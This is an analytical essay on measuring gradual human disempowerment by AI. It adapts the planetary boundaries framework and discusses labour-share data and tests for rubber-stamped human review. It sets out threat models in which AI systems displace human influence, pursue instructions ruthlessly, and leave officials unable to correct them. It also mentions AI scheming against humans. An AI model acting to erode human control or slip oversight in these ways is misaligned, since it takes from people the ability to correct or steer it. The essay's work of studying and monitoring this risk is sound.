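# Measurable control variables for gradual human disempowerment by AI

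## Gradual disempowerment and what a control variable must do

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation in them. Companies, governments and individuals hand over one task after another, each for a reason that seems good at the time. Together, these handovers eventually leave people unable to change the course of their own societies, though no single event marks the loss.

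Anyone who wants to stop gradual disempowerment before it becomes irreversible needs a quantity to watch, because there will be no clear warning. Such a quantity is called a control variable, a term from the planetary boundaries framework, in which scientists propose limits on human pressure on the Earth. Candidates for AI include the share of national income that pays for human work, the share of decisions people delegate to AI systems, and how well people work when they lose access to AI.

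### Why societies might stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They begin by asking why economies and states mostly serve human interests. People influence them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have an implicit influence that is easier to overlook, because economies need workers, states need taxpayers and officials, and a culture needs people to make things and pass them on. A government that depends on its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, whatever its leaders think of them.

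AI can weaken both supports. Once machines do the work better or more cheaply, the need for people shrinks, and so does the incentive to look after them. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version of the paper published at a machine-learning conference in 2025, gives the example of a state that lives mainly on taxes on AI profits. Such a state has little reason to ensure its citizens are represented. They may still vote, but the state has AI tools to shape their beliefs, and they have less to withhold if it ignores them.

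A problem profile from a careers-advice organisation, 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, breaks the argument into six claims:

1. Large societal systems are at present roughly aligned with human interests.
2. Votes, consumer demand and the need for human labour and thought help to keep them so.
3. Systems that rely less on people and more on AI will serve people less well.
4. AI may win key roles partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, which makes the drift worse.
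5. Misalignment in one system spreads to others, as when economic power buys political power.
6. People could therefore lose their influence, perhaps for good, and in the extreme case humanity could die out.

The argument for gradual disempowerment depends mostly on the claim that institutions will serve people worse as they rely on them less. This is plausible, but it need not always hold. Rich democracies, for example, spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour they no longer need. A defender of the argument would answer that pensioners vote, and that workers expect to become pensioners. A good control variable would help to determine how far the claim holds.

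The profile also describes how the loss could happen without any deception by the AI systems. A financial firm deploys AI traders that outperform human ones, and politicians win elections with AI advisers. These early adopters gain power, so their rivals copy them. Later, a corporate board overrules its AI and the share price falls, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find that they do not understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. Signs that the system as a whole is drifting away from human interests appear last. This order complicates measurement, because the usual measures of success rise in the early stages.

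Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment in the economy, culture and the state. Relative disempowerment can leave people comfortable, even richer than before, but without a real say. Markets, for instance, may become too fast and complex for any human to take a meaningful part in them. Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure what they need to live. Statistics on income, health and life expectancy would show absolute disempowerment, though probably late, but would not show relative disempowerment.

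It is unclear how likely gradual disempowerment is. 80,000 Hours describes itself as very uncertain, and its profile lists reasons for doubt: capable AI may help people through the problem, or a catastrophe may be very unlikely as long as AI systems do not scheme against humans. Some versions of apparent disempowerment might even be good, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management. The concept itself is also unsettled. About a year after the original paper, its co-author David Krueger wrote in *Ten Different Ways of Thinking about Gradual Disempowerment* that the concept and the argument for its danger still seemed "jumbled together". He adds that the process could already be seen in advertising, corporate media and money in politics, which makes it unclear how far back to go. This complicates measurement because a time series of lost influence has no obvious first year.

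### Slow loss and sudden collapse

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's prospects. Most writing on existential risk from AI has pictured a sudden event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe occurs, typically caused by a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse without recovery. In the paper's example, set in 2040, years of AI-driven manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and job losses have worn down public trust and economic stability. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents, and market crashes, riots and wars follow.

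Gradual disempowerment belongs on the accumulative side, though the fit is not exact. In Kasirzadeh's pathway, resilience declines until there is a crash, but the pathway that Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no crash. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also allows that the process may involve only gradual institutional change and may leave people numerous and prosperous. This difference affects what to measure. Someone worried about collapse would track how well power grids, banks and public trust can absorb a shock, whereas the concern in disempowerment is whether people can still change outcomes, and a society could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

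In response to the objection that many small, interacting harms are too complex to track, Kasirzadeh argues that this complexity is why monitoring is essential. The paper recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk. The argument shows that monitoring would be valuable, but not whether it would work. Kasirzadeh also declines to estimate the critical thresholds, saying only that an estimate should draw on risk assessment, historical precedent and expert consensus, and be updated regularly.

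Existing safety tests do not measure gradual disempowerment. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate catastrophic risks. According to Chin, the leading AI companies typically build their capability assessments around three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and sudden loss of control. Gradual loss is not among them and would be hard to add, because a capability test examines one model, whereas gradual disempowerment results from how millions of people and organisations use many models.

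### What a cloudy lake teaches about limits

The shallow lake is ecologists' standard example of slow pressure leading to sudden change, and it helps define the terms used here. Fertiliser washes off the fields and phosphorus builds up in the water. The lake stays clear for years, then quickly turns green and cloudy and stays that way.

The phosphorus concentration is the *control variable*, a measurable quantity that people track, and if possible limit, because they think the state of a larger system depends on it. The clarity of the water is the *response variable*, which is what bathers and anglers care about. A *threshold* is a value of the control variable at which the response changes sharply. A *tipping point* is a threshold beyond which the change feeds itself and continues without further pressure. In the lake, algae shade the plants on the bottom and the plants die. Their roots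 no longer hold the mud, so waves stir up mud and nutrients, the water darkens further and more algae grow.

Some thresholds involve no such feedback. If the council closes the beach whenever visibility falls below one metre, the number of swimmers drops sharply at that point but recovers as soon as the water clears.

A *boundary* is a limit that people choose, usually short of a suspected threshold or of the point where risk starts to rise. Choosing one means deciding how much risk to run, so two councils with the same data about a lake could reasonably set different boundaries, even though the lake's threshold is the same for both.

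A system shows *hysteresis* when returning a control variable to its old value does not restore the old state. Suppose, using invented figures, that the lake turns cloudy at 100 micrograms of phosphorus per litre and clears again only when the level has fallen to 40. At 70 micrograms the lake may be clear or cloudy, depending on its past, so the council cannot tell which from the phosphorus reading alone. It also needs the lake's history or a direct look at the water.

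For AI, the response variable is human influence over outcomes, which makes the comparison with lakes less exact. A lake scientist can measure clarity by lowering a white disc into the water until it disappears from sight, but no comparable instrument exists for human influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control at the scale of humanity as the collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine what future humanity inhabits. But humanity has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop that an inspector could examine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* introduces a scale of effective human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong effective influence), purely as conceptual shorthand. A single number leaves out how influence is spread among people and which decisions they can still contest. Measuring formal authority instead would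 not solve the problem, because people can keep formal authority after losing effective influence.

The same work treats disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and also permanently lose every realistic means of restoring it. This is the extreme case of hysteresis, in which no reduction in the control variable brings back the old state.

Some of the feedback loops in the argument could produce a tipping point. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on shaping policy and public opinion, which brings more profit and weaker resistance. *Gradual disempowerment monthly roundup*, a series on current events by authors of the original paper, describes economic interest in AI as already turning into political interest, through people acting for their own local reasons. But a feedback loop need not produce a tipping point, because it can be weak or damped by other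 forces. The argument does not establish whether these loops would run away, or at what level of any measurable quantity.

### The measures on offer

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each of the three systems. For the economy, they start from the labour share, the part of national income that goes to human work. They add the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries.

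Their cultural measures are the proportion of widely consumed content made mainly by AI, the number and depth of relationships between people and AI systems, and changes in how culture passes from one person to another. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand the law, and AI's role in legal processes, policy-making and propaganda. They would also track how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

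These measures vary widely in how well they would work as control variables. Statistical offices already publish data on the labour share. Nobody publishes a count of the major corporate decisions that AI mainly made, and it is not obvious how anybody could. When a director picks the top option from a list ranked by an AI, it is unclear which of them made the decision. The complexity of legislation is easier to score, but laws were growing longer and more complex well before language models existed. The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms is so close to the response variable that anyone who could measure it well would hardly need a control variable for politics, except as an early warning.

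The paper acknowledges that in many cases there is no outside reference point for judging how well a civilisation's core systems serve its people. A doctor can compare a patient with healthy people, but there is only one world economy. The paper also leaves open where the thresholds lie beyond which human influence is critically compromised, and how to tell AI that augments people from AI that displaces them. Its list therefore contains candidate control variables, none of which has a known response curve.

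*Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard, aims to gather indicators of AI's growing influence across economic, cultural and social systems. But human influence can't be worked out just by subtracting AI influence from a total. The monthly roundup follows individual events, such as the appearance of an AI "minister", Diella, in Albania. Such events are easy to notice but hard to use as control variables, because an appointment has no level that can rise or fall, and a title is little evidence of who makes the decisions.

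### Why heavy AI use does not show disempowerment

The post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* generalises this limitation, arguing that many proposed metrics do not distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write all of their code, the adoption figure is 100 per cent whether programmers have lost control of the software or are building things they could not build before.

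This is a serious defect because even the sign of the relation is unknown. Adding phosphorus never makes a lake clearer, but using more AI may well give people more influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise warns against assuming that dependence always causes disempowerment. Adoption figures can also understate disempowerment. A ministry that hands AI one task in a hundred may have handed over the one that determines the other ninety-nine, such as drafting the budget.

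The post proposes using other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular sector, to interpret adoption data. It also suggests several more direct approaches.

One of these borrows formal measures from the study of artificial agents. *Empowerment*, in the technical sense, is the channel capacity from a person's actions $A$ to later states of the world $S'$:

$$C = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

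Here $I$ is mutual information, so $C$ is the most information that a choice of action can carry into the future. Four buttons that reliably lead to four different outcomes give $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, while four that all do the same thing give 0 bits. An alternative measure, *POWER*, is the value an agent could expect by acting optimally, averaged over many possible goals.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) criticizes both measures. POWER depends on the choice of goals to average over, and it doesn't distinguish control from luck, so a person who receives large rewards whatever they do scores high despite controlling nothing. Empowerment avoids those two problems, but it doesn't depend on what the person wants, so a fall in it doesn't show how much less they can achieve of what they want. The measuring post gives a simpler counterexample: someone who receives a remote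 control for the universe, with no explanation of the buttons, would score extremely high on the formula but is not particularly empowered. A commenter adds that working directly with sound waves makes any sound possible, yet doesn't empower a composer the way a piano does.

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) shows that an AI assistant that raises one person's empowerment can reduce another's influence. A sum of individual empowerment scores could therefore rise while a large group of people loses influence.

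The post next suggests asking whether people can predict important features of a system's behaviour. One could test this by giving officials a set of new cases, asking them what the automated benefits system will decide, and comparing their answers with its decisions. The post's own example is an artist, who is empowered if they can realise a particular vision, whereas prompting current AI art tools is more like curation. Prediction seems necessary for influence in most cases, but it is clearly not sufficient, since a prisoner can predict tomorrow's timetable without being able to change it.

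People can also report whether they feel disempowered. Surveys are cheap and repeatable, and they may pick up losses that no researcher thought to look for. They fail when people lose influence without noticing. Another commenter gives the example of the humans in *The Matrix*, who believe they are living in the late 1990s and would presumably report no problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of conversations with chatbots, distinguishes the situational disempowerment of an individual user from a more permanent, structural kind. Survey answers about situational disempowerment are also weak evidence about who controls the economy.

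The post's most concrete idea is a test for rubber-stamping, the approval of AI decisions without real scrutiny. Testers send the human overseer examples that should be flagged and count how many the overseer misses. Suppose a reviewer approves 98 per cent of an AI's recommendations. That rate could come from a careful reviewer checking an excellent AI or a bored reviewer checking a mediocre one. If the reviewer catches 18 of 20 seeded errors, the high approval rate probably reflects good recommendations, but if the reviewer catches only 2, the approvals are almost no evidence that the recommendations are good.

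A commenter who likes the idea points out that testers will tend to seed the failures they expect and can easily define. The commenter also notes that the test ignores institutional incentives, such as fear of liability, and slow responses to correctly identified faults, both of which can make oversight fail even when the reviewer is competent. A reviewer could therefore have a high catch rate even if nobody acts on the problems they find.

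### Four tests for a candidate

None of these works gives a standard for choosing among candidate control variables. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close when it calls for indicators of how often AI shapes consequential decisions, how much influence humans retain and what thresholds apply. The difficulties so far suggest four tests for any proposed variable.

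1. It tracks influence and not mere AI use. Picture two offices that use AI equally heavily. In one, the AI carries out what people have decided; in the other, people sign what the AI has decided. A good measure gives different readings for the two. The share of code that AI writes fails this test, while the catch rate for seeded errors passes it, at least for the reviewers it covers.

2. There is evidence of how influence responds to it. A plausible story about the direction is a start, but experiments, history or comparisons between countries should at least establish the sign. A numerical limit demands more, namely some knowledge of the shape: whether influence declines steadily as the variable moves, or holds up for a long while and then drops.

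3. People can measure it repeatedly and cannot easily game it. A one-off survey gives no trend, and neither does a statistic whose definition changes every year. Any figure with consequences attached also invites manipulation. A company that must keep a human in 90 per cent of its decisions can hire somebody to click "approve". Krueger worries more broadly that societies already manage more and more of life by optimising metrics that cannot capture everything that matters, and offers this as one way of understanding gradual disempowerment itself. A badly chosen control variable would add to the trouble.

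4. Someone can act on it in time. The variable has to move while people still have the means to respond, and some person or body needs both the power and a reason to do so. Speed matters here as much as position. If a variable drifts by four percentage points a year and a new law takes three years to bite, a boundary less than twelve points short of the threshold comes too late.

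## Planetary boundaries as the model for control variables

The planetary boundaries framework proposes limits on nine ways people disturb the Earth. *Planetary Boundaries* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009) introduced the framework and put numbers on seven of the limits. Other teams have since revised the numbers, and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research now publishes new readings every year. The framework is therefore a useful example of how people choose control variables for a system too large to experiment on, and of what can go wrong.

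### How scientists place a boundary

The method has five steps.

1. Choose an Earth-system process, such as the climate or the nitrogen cycle. Rockström and colleagues looked for processes whose disruption could cause unacceptable global change. The change also had to be near enough for today's decisions to affect it.

2. Choose a control variable. It should apply to every subsystem that the boundary covers, follow changes in the process reliably and have good data behind it. The 2009 choices were pragmatic. The extinction rate measures final damage, the mineral saturation of seawater is a proxy, and the flow of phosphorus into the oceans is a human pressure.

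3. Take a baseline. The framework uses the Holocene, the unusually stable period of roughly the last 11,700 years. Farming and complex societies developed in it, so people know that it can support them.

4. Estimate a zone of uncertainty, the range of values in which a threshold or a dangerous level might lie.

5. Place the boundary at the lower end of that zone. Each position assumes that people have crossed none of the other boundaries.

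The second step mixes measures of pressure with measures of damage, and this matters for AI. A measure of final damage, such as the extinction rate, is close to what people care about, but it rises only once species are already gone. A measure of pressure changes earlier but is less closely connected to the harm. Company spending on AI would measure pressure, and the number of AI decisions that people tried and failed to overturn would measure damage.

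### The climate boundary

The climate boundary has two control variables. One is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, measured in parts per million (ppm). The other is radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance since pre-industrial times, measured in watts per square metre.

The carbon dioxide limit is based mainly on past ice cover. Data covering 65 million years suggest that the planet was largely free of ice until the concentration fell to about 450 ± 100 ppm. The threshold for losing the large polar ice sheets could therefore lie between 350 and 550 ppm, and Rockström and colleagues set the boundary at 350 ppm.

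They had two further reasons for caution. First, climate models that include only fast feedbacks, such as changes in clouds and water vapour, gave about 3°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, but adding slow feedbacks, such as shrinking ice sheets, raised the estimate to about 6°C. Second, Arctic summer ice was already retreating fast at the 2009 concentration of 387 ppm.

Thompson (2026), in *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them*, reports the latest carbon dioxide reading as 426 ppm and notes that the concentration passed 350 ppm in 1987. The forcing figure comes from Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), a visual companion to the Potsdam assessment.

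| Control variable | Pre-industrial level | Boundary | Zone of uncertainty in 2009 | 2026 reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 280 ppm | 350 ppm | 350–550 ppm | 426 ppm |
| Radiative forcing | 0 | +1.0 W/m² | +1.0 to +1.5 W/m² | +3.1 W/m² |

The two variables describe the same process, but forcing now looks worse than carbon dioxide. Carbon dioxide is still inside its zone, even using the stricter upper end of 450 ppm reported in Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold*, while forcing is at twice the upper end of its own. Rockström and colleagues had treated the two limits as equivalent because, at the time, the cooling effect of airborne particles cancelled out the warming from other greenhouse gases, but they warned that this balance could change. Someone who watched only carbon dioxide would now be too optimistic, which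 is a reason to track more than one variable for human influence as well.

According to the Planetary Health Check (2026), people have crossed seven of the nine boundaries. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) places climate, the biosphere, nutrient flows and synthetic substances in the high-risk zone. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk, while ozone and airborne particles remain within their limits.

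In 2009 the number of boundaries crossed was three, and the increase since then partly reflects changes in measurement as well as a worsening planet. In 2009 there was no limit for synthetic substances, and the freshwater limit was a volume of water consumed. Scientists now measure fresh water by the share of land where river flow or soil moisture departs from its normal range. Readings can also jump between editions. Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries* gives the remaining forest cover as 59 per cent in its summary of the 2025 assessment, and the 2026 companion gives 64 per cent. Forests do not grow back that fast, so new data or a new method probably explains the difference. Any series on human influence would need the same caution, since a change in a survey question could look like a recovery in influence.

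### Limits with no threshold behind them

Crossing a boundary raises the risk of crossing a threshold but does not make it certain. Katherine Richardson, an Earth-system scientist whom Thompson quotes, compares a crossed boundary to high blood pressure, which raises the risk of a heart attack.

Some planetary boundaries have no known global threshold. Rockström and colleagues thought land use was unlikely to have one, but they still proposed that farmers should cultivate no more than 15 per cent of the world's ice-free land. One reason was that clearing land reduces the carbon it can store, which makes crossing a climate threshold more likely. The other was that local collapses can add up to a global problem, even if each has a separate cause.

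The Antarctic ozone hole is a textbook example of a threshold, and people crossed it without expecting to. Rockström and colleagues nevertheless set the ozone boundary for the layer outside the polar regions, where they saw no clear threshold, because thinning there would harm far more people. They set the maximum loss at 5 per cent.

Even a well-understood threshold does not determine where the boundary should go. Shells made of aragonite, a form of calcium carbonate, start to dissolve when seawater's aragonite saturation falls below 1. Corals and other organisms suffer well before that, so the 2009 boundary was set at 80 per cent of the pre-industrial value of 3.44, or about 2.75. Rockström and colleagues called this value subjective.

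A limit on delegated decisions, for example, would therefore not require a proven tipping point. Evidence that the risk rises as more decisions are delegated would be enough. This matters because ecologists still argue about how common tipping points are in nature.

### Choosing variables by how well they predict failure

Rockström and colleagues chose their control variables by expert judgement. *An Empirically Grounded Data-Driven Methodology for Setting Planetary Boundaries thresholds* (Ben Uri, Stenzel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical method for boundaries whose effects vary from place to place. The method divides the map into grid cells, records whether the ecosystem in each cell has degraded, and searches for the value of a control variable that best separates degraded cells from healthy ones. The paper tests the method on the share of plant growth that people appropriate,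 for example by harvesting crops. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson and colleagues, 2023) had proposed this share as a control variable for the biosphere.

An invented example with ten regions shows how it works. In the four degraded regions, people take 45, 38, 30 and 18 per cent of plant growth. In the six healthy regions, they take 32, 22, 15, 12, 10 and 5 per cent. Every possible cut-off catches some of the degraded regions and raises some false alarms:

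| Cut-off | Degraded regions above it | Healthy regions above it | Difference between the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 50 points |
| 25% | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 58 points |
| 16% | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 67 points |
| 8% | 4 of 4 (100%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 17 points |

Plotting the first rate against the second for all cut-offs produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A common rule is to pick the cut-off with the largest difference, which here is 16 per cent. Ben Uri and colleagues find the best cut-off for each of several indicators of damage and take the median as the local limit. They then add up the cells that exceed this limit to derive a global boundary.

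The area under the curve measures how well the variable separates degraded regions from healthy ones, without requiring a choice of cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen degraded region has a higher reading than a randomly chosen healthy one. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the degraded region has the higher reading in 21 of them, so the area is 21/24 = 0.875. Guessing would give an area of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. If population density ranked only 15 of the 24 pairs correctly, its area would be 0.625, and appropriated plant growth would be the better control variable.

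This improves on expert judgement but still requires some. The rule for choosing the cut-off treats a missed failure and a false alarm as equally bad. Someone who considered a false alarm twice as bad as a miss would set the cut-off at 35 per cent using the same data. A large area under the curve also shows only that a variable predicts damage. If degraded land attracts a certain kind of farming, the farming will predict degradation without causing it, and limiting it may achieve little.

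A more serious problem for AI is that the method relies on observed failures, and there has been no civilisation-wide disempowerment. Earth scientists face a similar difficulty. Anderies, Barfuss and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conceptualizing World-Earth System resilience* that nobody can test the planet's resilience by crossing a global threshold and watching what happens. The ROC method avoids this difficulty by using cases of local damage, which are plentiful.

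Researchers could try the same with AI by studying hospitals, companies and government departments. They could count a failure whenever people tried to overrule or withdraw an AI system and could not. With a few hundred cases, they could test whether the share of decisions delegated to AI or the number of planted errors that human reviewers catch better predicts failure.

However, local results might not hold for a whole society. A department that loses control of an AI system can hire outside experts, borrow staff from elsewhere or appeal to a minister. Those options become harder to use if every institution depends on similar systems. Local data would then make a society look more robust than it is, and a limit derived from them would be too lenient.

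### Three objections to setting boundaries

Critics have long complained that global totals hide local differences. For airborne particles, the global control variable is the difference in haze between the two hemispheres. It stands at 0.06, below the limit of 0.1, yet Sangomla notes that South Asia has exceeded its regional limit. Rockström and colleagues admitted this weakness in 2009, when they said that their limits for land and fresh water were global aggregates and that the regional distribution was critical. Researchers have since worked on limits at smaller scales. A 2025 study cited by Globaïa found that 60 per cent of the world's land had crossed local limits for biosphere health.

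That reply works for ecology because satellites can survey every cell. No comparable survey exists for delegation to AI, and a low worldwide average could hide a country whose tax office or courts can no longer function without AI.

Another objection is that the limits embed value judgements, so a number from Earth-system science can look like a discovery when it is partly a choice. *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework* (2020), by environmental governance researchers Frank Biermann and Rakhyun Kim, reviews this debate. Rockström and colleagues acknowledge that the position of a boundary depends on how much risk the global community is willing to take and on how well societies can cope with the damage, but they maintain that the thresholds themselves exist regardless of what people prefer.

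The reply is fair, but it leaves open who should decide. All 29 people who wrote the 2009 paper worked at institutions in Europe, the United States or Australia, and they chose the cautious end of each zone on everyone's behalf. This problem is worse for gradual disempowerment, because a small panel of experts deciding how much influence humanity could safely give up would be making the sort of decision that people are supposed to keep.

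In *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity* (2018), the ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm rejected the idea of a global threshold for biodiversity loss. They argued that a boundary could do harm, because governments may read it as permission to keep destroying nature until they reach it. Some of the framework's language invites that reading. Rockström and colleagues write that within the boundaries humanity "has the flexibility to choose a myriad of pathways".

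The original paper has an answer. It reports no known global threshold for biodiversity, and it sets each limit where risk begins to rise, assuming that no other limit has been crossed. Seven have been crossed, so nobody can treat the room left under the others as safe. This is a good answer to a scientist, but I doubt it would restrain a finance minister looking for land to develop.

A company that delegates 10 per cent of its major decisions to AI could likewise treat a limit of 40 per cent as permission to delegate more. Requiring the company to justify every increase, or limiting how fast the share can rise as well as how high, would reduce that temptation.

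### From planetary limits to catastrophe and AI

Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh connected planetary boundaries to the study of global catastrophes in *Integrating the Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk Paradigms* (2014). Research on boundaries defined environmental limits precisely but was vague about how crossing them would affect people. Research on catastrophic risk focused on the fate of civilisation but lacked a precise definition of a catastrophe. Baum and Handoh's framework covers both human and natural systems and treats crossing a threshold as probabilistic. They illustrated it with disruption of the phosphorus cycle.

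Their work uses a human outcome as the response variable but still starts from an environmental pressure. So does later work such as *Managing and mitigating future public health risks*, which describes planetary boundaries as one accepted way of thinking about existential global risks. In gradual disempowerment, both the pressure and the outcome are social, and no chemistry or physics suggests where a threshold might be.

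*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) applies the economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut, which builds on the planetary boundaries framework, to AI. The Doughnut's outer ring shows environmental limits, its inner ring shows basic social needs, and a good economy stays between the two. O'Neill and colleagues argue that an AI tasked with maximising economic growth is more dangerous than one tasked with getting everybody into the Doughnut. They call the second approach satisficing, by which they mean meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any single goal to the extreme.

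O'Neill and colleagues also sketch a hypothetical scenario, which is not a forecast. In it, AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity, while employment, equality and social cohesion get worse. It reduces land conversion and nutrient pollution but adds to climate change and water use. None of these entries measures whether people can still change decisions. Raworth's original inner ring does include political voice, but an AI could bring everyone into the Doughnut on most of its dimensions while leaving them no say in how it did so. O'Neill and colleagues address that danger separately, by favoring AI tools under human control rather than agents that decide for people.

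Two features of the Doughnut are still worth borrowing. The first is its use of floors, since human influence needs to stay above a minimum, whereas most planetary boundaries are ceilings on a pressure. The second is that its standards are not interchangeable, so a higher income would not compensate for the loss of a vote. A single index of human influence that averaged income and voting would hide that loss.

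### What to compare human influence with

The planetary boundaries framework can use the Holocene as a baseline because it was stable, lasted for millennia and suited human societies. *Diagnosing earth's tipping points* calls it the reference point for the desired state of the planet. Human influence has no comparable baseline period, and Anderies and colleagues note that large social systems evolve in an open-ended way and may have no stable long-run state.

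The past is not an obvious ideal either. For most of recorded history, most people had no formal say in how their rulers governed, and many were enslaved. Modern democracies can be unresponsive too. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002. When a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. If the baseline came from such a period, a government that already ignored most of its citizens would count as healthy, and replacing its officials with AI might barely change the measured value.

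A baseline that recorded only votes and policy outcomes would also omit the implicit influence people have because others need their labour. Medieval peasants, for example, had no vote, but their lords needed them to bring in the harvest.

A recent period with good data, such as the years just before chatbots came into wide use, could serve as a practical baseline. Rockström and colleagues did something similar in the planetary framework when they compared ozone levels with measurements from 1964 to 1980. Researchers could use a recent baseline to tell whether people's influence is rising or falling, but not to decide how much influence people ought to have. Using it as a target would preserve whatever inequalities existed at the time.

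Another option is to set a minimum that doesn't refer to any past society, such as people being able to take back a task from AI within a fixed time and at a bearable cost. A city could test this by running its benefits office without AI for a week each year and recording how many claims staff handled correctly. This standard addresses the worry about irreversibility better than any historical average does, and it doesn't require people to agree on which past era was best. But it covers only tasks that people know they have handed over, and a city could pass the test every year while its residents had no say in who received benefits.

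## Economic dependence and the labour share

Economic dependence on human work is the only candidate variable with a long baseline. Official records of the share of American income that goes to employees begin in 1929, and the share is on course to reach its lowest level yet in 2026. A low share is a warning about human influence only if people's influence depends on others needing their work. The closest historical test of that assumption comes from countries that depend on oil revenue.

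### From pay to political influence

Companies and states have a reason to serve people as long as they need people's work. Kulveit and colleagues draw here on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive as they came to rely on citizens for taxes and military service. Workers also spend their pay, so companies compete to make what workers want.

If AI did most of the work, income would go to whoever owns the AI. Household spending, which makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, would shrink relative to the rest of the economy unless somebody redistributed the money. A finance ministry might then gain more from a new data centre than from a new school. The change can start earlier, because companies and individuals stop paying for training in skills they expect AI to make worthless. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

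Any of these links could break. For instance, voters can make the finance ministry build the school anyway. Pay is also a poor measure of how much others need a worker. Refuse collectors earn a small share of national income, but residents notice within days if they stop work. Their leverage comes from the damage a strike would do and from how hard they are to replace, neither of which the labour share measures.

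Wages may be an even more misleading indicator. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified simulation, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over tasks until none remain for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so a government that tracked wages would see improvement until quite late.

### Why the published figures differ

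Kulveit and colleagues put the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work, at about 60 per cent of US GDP and call it remarkably stable for over a century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports an official business figure of 52.7 per cent for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), citing Commerce Department data, gives 49.6 per cent for the same quarter.

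These figures measure different things:

| Measure | Part of the economy | Whose pay counts | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share in Kulveit and colleagues | Whole economy | Employees, plus an estimate for the self-employed | About 60%, as a long-run level |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics labour share | Businesses outside farming | Employees, plus an estimate for the self-employed | 52.7%, third quarter of 2026 |
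| Employee pay in gross domestic income | Whole economy | Employees only | 49.6%, third quarter of 2026 |

Much of the difficulty in measuring the labour share comes from self-employment. A plumber who owns a van and earns $80,000 receives some of that for work and some as a return on the van, and statisticians have to estimate the split. The measured share also depends on which sectors are included. A figure for the whole economy covers government, where pay makes up most of the recorded income, and housing, where almost none of it is pay.

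The labour share can vary widely depending on how it is defined. In a hypothetical economy with an income of 100, employees earn 50, the self-employed earn 8 for their work, and 16 goes on replacing worn-out machines and buildings. Counting only employee pay, the labour share is 50 per cent. Adding the self-employed raises it to 58 per cent. Also subtracting the 16 from total income, because nobody can spend it on anything else, raises it to 58/84, or 69 per cent.

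The ten-point gap between the 60 per cent and 49.6 per cent figures is therefore partly due to a change of definition. But the share has also fallen within a single series. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the official business figure falling from 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 per cent in early 2026. That series does not fit Kulveit and colleagues' description of a stable share.

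### How much of the fall is due to AI

Most of the fall in the business labour share happened too early for current AI to have caused it. Since 2010 the share has mostly stood between 54 and 57 per cent, so at least two-thirds of the decline from the 1960 peak came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low* (Sunil, 2026) names automation, globalisation and weaker unions as causes.

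Economists disagree about how much each cause contributed to the fall in the labour share. *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) attributes roughly half of the worldwide fall to cheaper equipment, especially computers, which led companies to replace workers with machines. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) considers the move of labour-intensive production abroad the most promising explanation and finds little support for declining union membership as a cause. It also traces about a third of the fall in the published US figures to the way statisticians estimate the pay of the self-employed.

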